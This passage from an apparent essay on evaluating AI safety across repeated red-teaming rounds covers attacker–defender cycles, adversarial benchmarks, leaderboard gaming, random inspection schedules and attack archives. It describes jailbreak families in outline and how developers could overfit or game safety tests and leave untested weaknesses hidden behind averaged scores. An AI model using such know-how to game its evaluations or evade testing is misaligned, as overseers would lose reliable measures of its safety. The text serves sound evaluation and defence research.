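| 1 | 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 2 | 0.2 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 3 | 0.4 | succeeds | fails (variation at 0.33) |
| 4 | 0.6 | succeeds | fails (variation at 0.53) |
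| 5 | 0.8 | succeeds | fails (variation at 0.73) |

With the longer reach, the developer uses each attack to prepare for the one two rounds later. It can do this because it knows the order of the attacks, so an evaluator would make the developer's job harder by shuffling them.

Small differences between the two sides' methods can greatly change how many failures the evaluator finds. If the evaluator has 100 attacks and the developer moves in hundredths of the circle, each variation can land exactly on the next attack, and the evaluator finds one failure. If the developer moves in ninety-ninths and the reach is 0.0001, the evaluator finds 100. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real model, so an evaluator can't use the formula to predict how many rounds will produce failures. Fixes in this game also never wear off, so a cycle is impossible from the start.

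Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that a fix protects only against similar attacks. They trained three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, then tried 2,999 others. In all three, how often the model refused a new prompt depended strongly on how close the prompt was to a training prompt in the model's internal representation. Scores on a general-knowledge test changed by no more than two percentage points, and the models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, so they hadn't broken down or started refusing everything. The experiment covered one round of training, so it didn't test the repeated game.

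An evaluator can use this result to check a claimed fix by trying attacks that are increasingly different from the one it reported. If only close copies of that attack fail, the developer has blocked the reported example without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Tests that people rebuilt every round

Researchers have run repeated contests of this kind since 2019, mostly on ordinary language tasks. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write statements that a model would misjudge. The model had to decide from a short passage whether each statement was true, false or impossible to judge. Other people checked each apparent error. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on everything collected so far and asked the writers to fool it.

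The share of statements that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, then rose slightly to 8.6% in the third, which added news, fiction and other new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the first two rounds, the rate fell again, to 6.9%. Without Wikipedia passages in all three rounds, the overall rise could have looked like a setback for the model.

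Nie and colleagues also tested models on every round's examples, which gives a small cross-round table. These are the percentages of answers that RoBERTa, one type of model, got right. Guessing would get 33% right.

| Adversarial training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
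| Rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

The figures of 19.3 and 20.4 are low by design, because each test contains only statements that fooled that round's models. Once a model had trained on a round, further rounds didn't reduce its accuracy on that round's test. This looks like an arms race, although the models were trained on all the earlier data, which made forgetting unlikely.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public platform with four tasks. In one, trained analysts spent four rounds trying to fool a hate speech detector. The later models were the most accurate on every round's examples. Kiela and colleagues still warned of "cyclical 'progress'", in which writers concentrate on one weakness and improved models forget what mattered earlier. They advised evaluating models on all rounds and on good static tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more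 weight. This kind of testing is expensive. An example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary datasets, and the price tends to rise as models become harder to fool.

### Why further rounds can stop helping

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how much such rounds can improve a classifier. In their model, developers fit a classifier to the current data with an error rate of up to ε. Testers find everything the classifier gets wrong, and organisers mix those failures with the earlier data for the next round. At the end, the classifiers from all the rounds vote on each answer.

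If the starting data resemble the real task, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε². If ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25%. But Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases no number of further rounds reduces the error below ε²/8.

As rounds accumulate, a model can forget how to handle earlier attacks because each round's failures make up a smaller share of the data. With 20 equal parts, a classifier can get one part entirely wrong and still have an average error of only 5%. Likewise, if a developer's safety score is an average over 20 families of old attacks, the model could lose all protection against one family with little change in the score. Evaluators should therefore report each family's result separately, or at least the worst one.

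The proof concerns a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations, 100 on images and 50 on language. The error levelled off above zero in both, although a perfect score was possible. Disputed labels make this worse, because testers keep collecting examples that no classifier can get consistently right. Red teams have the same problem when judges disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

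A more elaborate design runs three such contests in sequence and combines their results. This reduces the error to order ε³ but takes nine rounds of data collection.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) report a more encouraging result in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Models trained on their 20 rounds of adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. This supports collecting adversarial examples over many rounds, but it doesn't show how much the last 17 rounds added to the first three.

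### What a published score gives away

Developers can also learn from scores alone. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant could climb a leaderboard without any skill. The entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The result scores well on the leaderboard's hidden answers but no better than chance on anything else. With *k* submissions and *N* hidden answers, the false gain is on the order of √(*k*/*N*).

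Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make the error on an ordinary leaderboard ten times as large, but it raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error by only about a quarter. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the website Kaggle, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, but entrants in that contest had hardly exploited the scores. Multiple accounts weaken the method. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that submits several versions of a model would pose the same problem.

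In safety tests, the Ladder would limit what a developer learns from scores, but the developer could still read any attack sent through its own service. The Ladder also repeats the previous best score whenever a model does worse, so it would hide the loss of a protection. An evaluator could use it to rank models, but would need to report declines separately.

### Three success rates for the same model

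Even a perfectly secret test has to measure the right thing. In the A/B example, when 90% of attackers use A and the defender puts 90% of its effort into stopping A, three different figures describe the model correctly.

| Question | Attack success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| How often do last round's attacks work now? | 19% |
| How often would attackers succeed if they responded to the current defence? | 55% |
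| How often do attacks work on average over a complete loop? | 35% |

The first figure suits a company that wants to know what is happening to its users this week. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs the second, because attackers will have time to respond. The third helps with long-term planning, such as how much to spend on cleaning up after attacks, but only if attackers and defenders keep going round in circles. If patches accumulated instead, the long-run rate would be 10%. None of the three figures accounts for families of attacks that nobody has found yet.

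The figure the evaluator reports also affects what the developer does. A developer judged on last round's attacks would move all its effort to defending against A, which lowers the reported rate from 19% to 15% but leaves B succeeding 60% of the time. If the evaluator instead reported the success rate of the attackers' best response, the developer would do best by dividing its effort equally. Attackers would then gain nothing by switching, so reporting this figure could stop the cycle as well as measure it.

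### Rerunning old attacks

Rerunning an archive of old attacks is useful mainly if play goes in cycles, because a rerun can then reveal that an old attack works again before attackers notice. Once play has settled, the archive gives the same results each time, and under steady improvement or an arms race the old attacks keep failing. Nobody knows in advance which course play will take, but reruns take little effort because the attacks already exist.

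*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026) shows why newer models need this check. An automated attacker succeeded 45.5% of the time on Google's Gemma 2, 68.7% on Gemma 3 and 33.9% on Gemma 4. Stored attacks from other generations worked 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. Protection therefore got worse from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, then improved with Gemma 4. These averages don't show whether any particular attack failed on Gemma 2 and worked again on Gemma 3, which a cycle would require.

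The main objection to keeping an archive of attacks is that it becomes a static attack set, and developers will train on it. Testers can still learn from a failure on the archive, but a pass is weak evidence that the model will resist new attacks. Storing attacks by family helps testers identify which kind of attack the model fails against. Wallace and colleagues, who built GPT-Red, keep separate collections of attacks from attackers that specialised in fake reasoning, false system instructions and unusual formatting.

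Archives also grow, and someone has to decide what to drop. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and similar systems, recommends dated snapshots and explicit rules for retiring old tasks. Dropping attacks that no longer work would be a mistake, because the archive is meant to detect when they start working again.

### Random tests

An evaluator who can't test everything can choose what to test at random. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who would gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) lists arms control, auditing and tax among the uses of these games. If the inspector always came on Mondays, people could break the rules on every other day, so in equilibrium both sides usually act at random.

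*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with 20 controls that applies equally to 20 families of attack. The evaluator tests eight each round, and each test has an 80% chance of revealing an existing weakness. The chance of catching a particular weakness is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one round, and 1 − 0.68³, or 69%, over three. The three-round figure assumes a fresh random draw each round. If the evaluator tested the same eight families every time, the developer could neglect the other 12 without being caught.

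Random choice removes the reward for specialising, but it doesn't necessarily reward balance. Suppose the evaluator in the A/B example waits until the model is final, then tosses a coin to decide whether to test A or B. If *q* is the share of effort on A, the developer can expect a success rate of

½(0.6 − 0.5*q*) + ½(0.1 + 0.5*q*) = 35%

whatever *q* is. A developer who has abandoned B does as well on average as one who protects against both. To favour the balanced developer, the evaluator would have to penalise bad results more than proportionally, for instance by publishing the worst result from several draws.

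Heavier penalties can also reduce neglect less than one might expect. If a developer saves *b* by neglecting a protection and loses *F* if caught, neglect is worthwhile only while the chance of being caught is below *b*/*F*. If a test costs the evaluator *c* and catching neglect is worth *v*, testing is worthwhile only if the developer neglects its protections more than a share *c*/*v* of the time. At equilibrium, doubling the penalty therefore halves the testing and leaves the neglect unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments that partly support it, in which higher penalties reduced inspection but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. Cheaper tests would reduce neglect in the model, because they lower *c*/*v*.

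An evaluator can do better by committing to a random test schedule in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that the inspected party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Since a developer can also count tests, the evaluator should publish the odds of each test but never announce which will be the last.

Random tests can encourage developers to protect against attacks the evaluator doesn't know about. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed public test can't guarantee the best result for society if important tasks lie outside it. With a hidden random test, the developer has a reason to prepare for anything it thinks might come up, including problems known only to its staff.

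Each round gives some of that uncertainty away. If an evaluator draws *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds from a universe of *U* tasks, Truong and colleagues' limit on the resulting loss grows in proportion to

*kt* / (*kt* + *U*)

If each round draws eight tasks from a hidden pool of 400, the amount of information leaked about the test reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes scores noisier. Adding tasks to fill gaps, for instance after users report a failure, can restore much of the test's benefit. Truong and colleagues tested these ideas by simulating developers with data from a general-knowledge benchmark, so the evidence for security tests is indirect. Outsiders also can't check a hidden test, so it is a poor basis for public accountability unless a trusted third party can inspect it.

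Testing with attacks drawn at random from old families takes less work than rerunning a full archive and serves the same purpose, so it too helps mainly when protection can lapse. If the draw includes attacks the developer has never seen, it helps under all four courses, because a developer can train to a fixed test in any of them.

### Designs that help under all four courses

Giving attackers the last move is the most direct way to measure the 55% in the A/B example. The developer commits to a defence, then attackers study it and respond. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking in this order, with a defender who anticipates the attacker's best reply. The gap between published defences' results against static and adaptive attacks shows how much the order can matter.

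This design also takes more computing than most, because finding new attacks can take far more computing than learning to stop them, as it did in Go. The result depends on the attackers' skill and how long they search, so an evaluator should state the budget and also run each year's attackers against last year's model. Otherwise, better attackers could make an improved model look worse. If a developer objects that real attackers know less about the defence than the testers do, the evaluator can publish a second result for attackers with less information, but information about a released system tends to spread.

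A single attacker may miss weaknesses that another would find, so several different kinds of attacker should make the last move. In Amazon's final tournament, one defender looked strong against every attacker except the best. People, search programs and trained attacking models are more likely to find different weaknesses than five versions of the same program. But adding attackers makes a model look worse even if nothing else changes. If each attacker independently breaks 20% of scenarios, five of them together will break about 67%. Comparisons between releases should therefore use the same number of attackers each time and report each attacker's results separately.

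Keeping whole families of attacks out of training makes it possible to test whether a defence works beyond its training examples. Holding back only a few rewordings is a much weaker test, since a fix usually protects against close copies. Nie and colleagues similarly held back some writers, using their examples only in the tests. Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa got 33.7% of these writers' examples right, compared with 32.8% for the whole test. After training on all three rounds, it got 49.7% of these writers' examples right and 53.7% of the whole test, so part of its progress apparently came from familiarity with particular writers.

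Keeping an attack family secret improves the measurement, but it leaves users exposed to a weakness that the developer could probably fix if told. A reasonable compromise is to report dangerous attacks at once and hold back only milder ones, for a fixed period. The evaluator then has to replace every family it reveals, and finding a truly new family is much harder than rewording an old one.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the cost to break a model, which remains a useful measure when every model eventually fails. In an arms race, attacks might still succeed 100% of the time while their cost rises from $50 to $50,000, which would be progress. For the best-defended models, searching for a successful attack is expensive and may yield only a lower bound on the cost. A single price can also hide large differences between kinds of harmful request, like those Davies reports. If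 attackers and defenders go round in circles, the cheapest attack may be an old one, so the search should begin with an archive of past attacks. An evaluator who pays only for new searches could report a high cost for a model that a year-old jailbreak would break in minutes.

Cross-round tables show which course play is taking and whether a large archive is worth keeping, though they don't protect a model by themselves. *CyberDual* (2026), a study of AI attackers and AI code reviewers, proposes a protocol for such tables but hasn't run it. For each pairing, testers would publish the success rate, the numbers behind it, any exclusions and a margin of error. They would also keep a frozen set of attacks out of training and count how often reviewers reject good code. In the ACEA arena, Shen and colleagues score how strong an attack would have been even when a filter blocks it. Without that score,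 a stronger filter and a weaker attacker would produce the same result.

Each new round adds a row and a column, so extending a table from 10 rounds to 11 takes 21 more sets of tests. It also requires working copies of old models. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a service that runs submitted models centrally, which lets researchers run a new test on an old model. Companies may be reluctant to hand over their models, but they could run the tests themselves under an outside auditor. Attackers could also use published results to choose which old methods to try again. Using code names and delaying publication would reduce that risk but make the results harder for outsiders to check.
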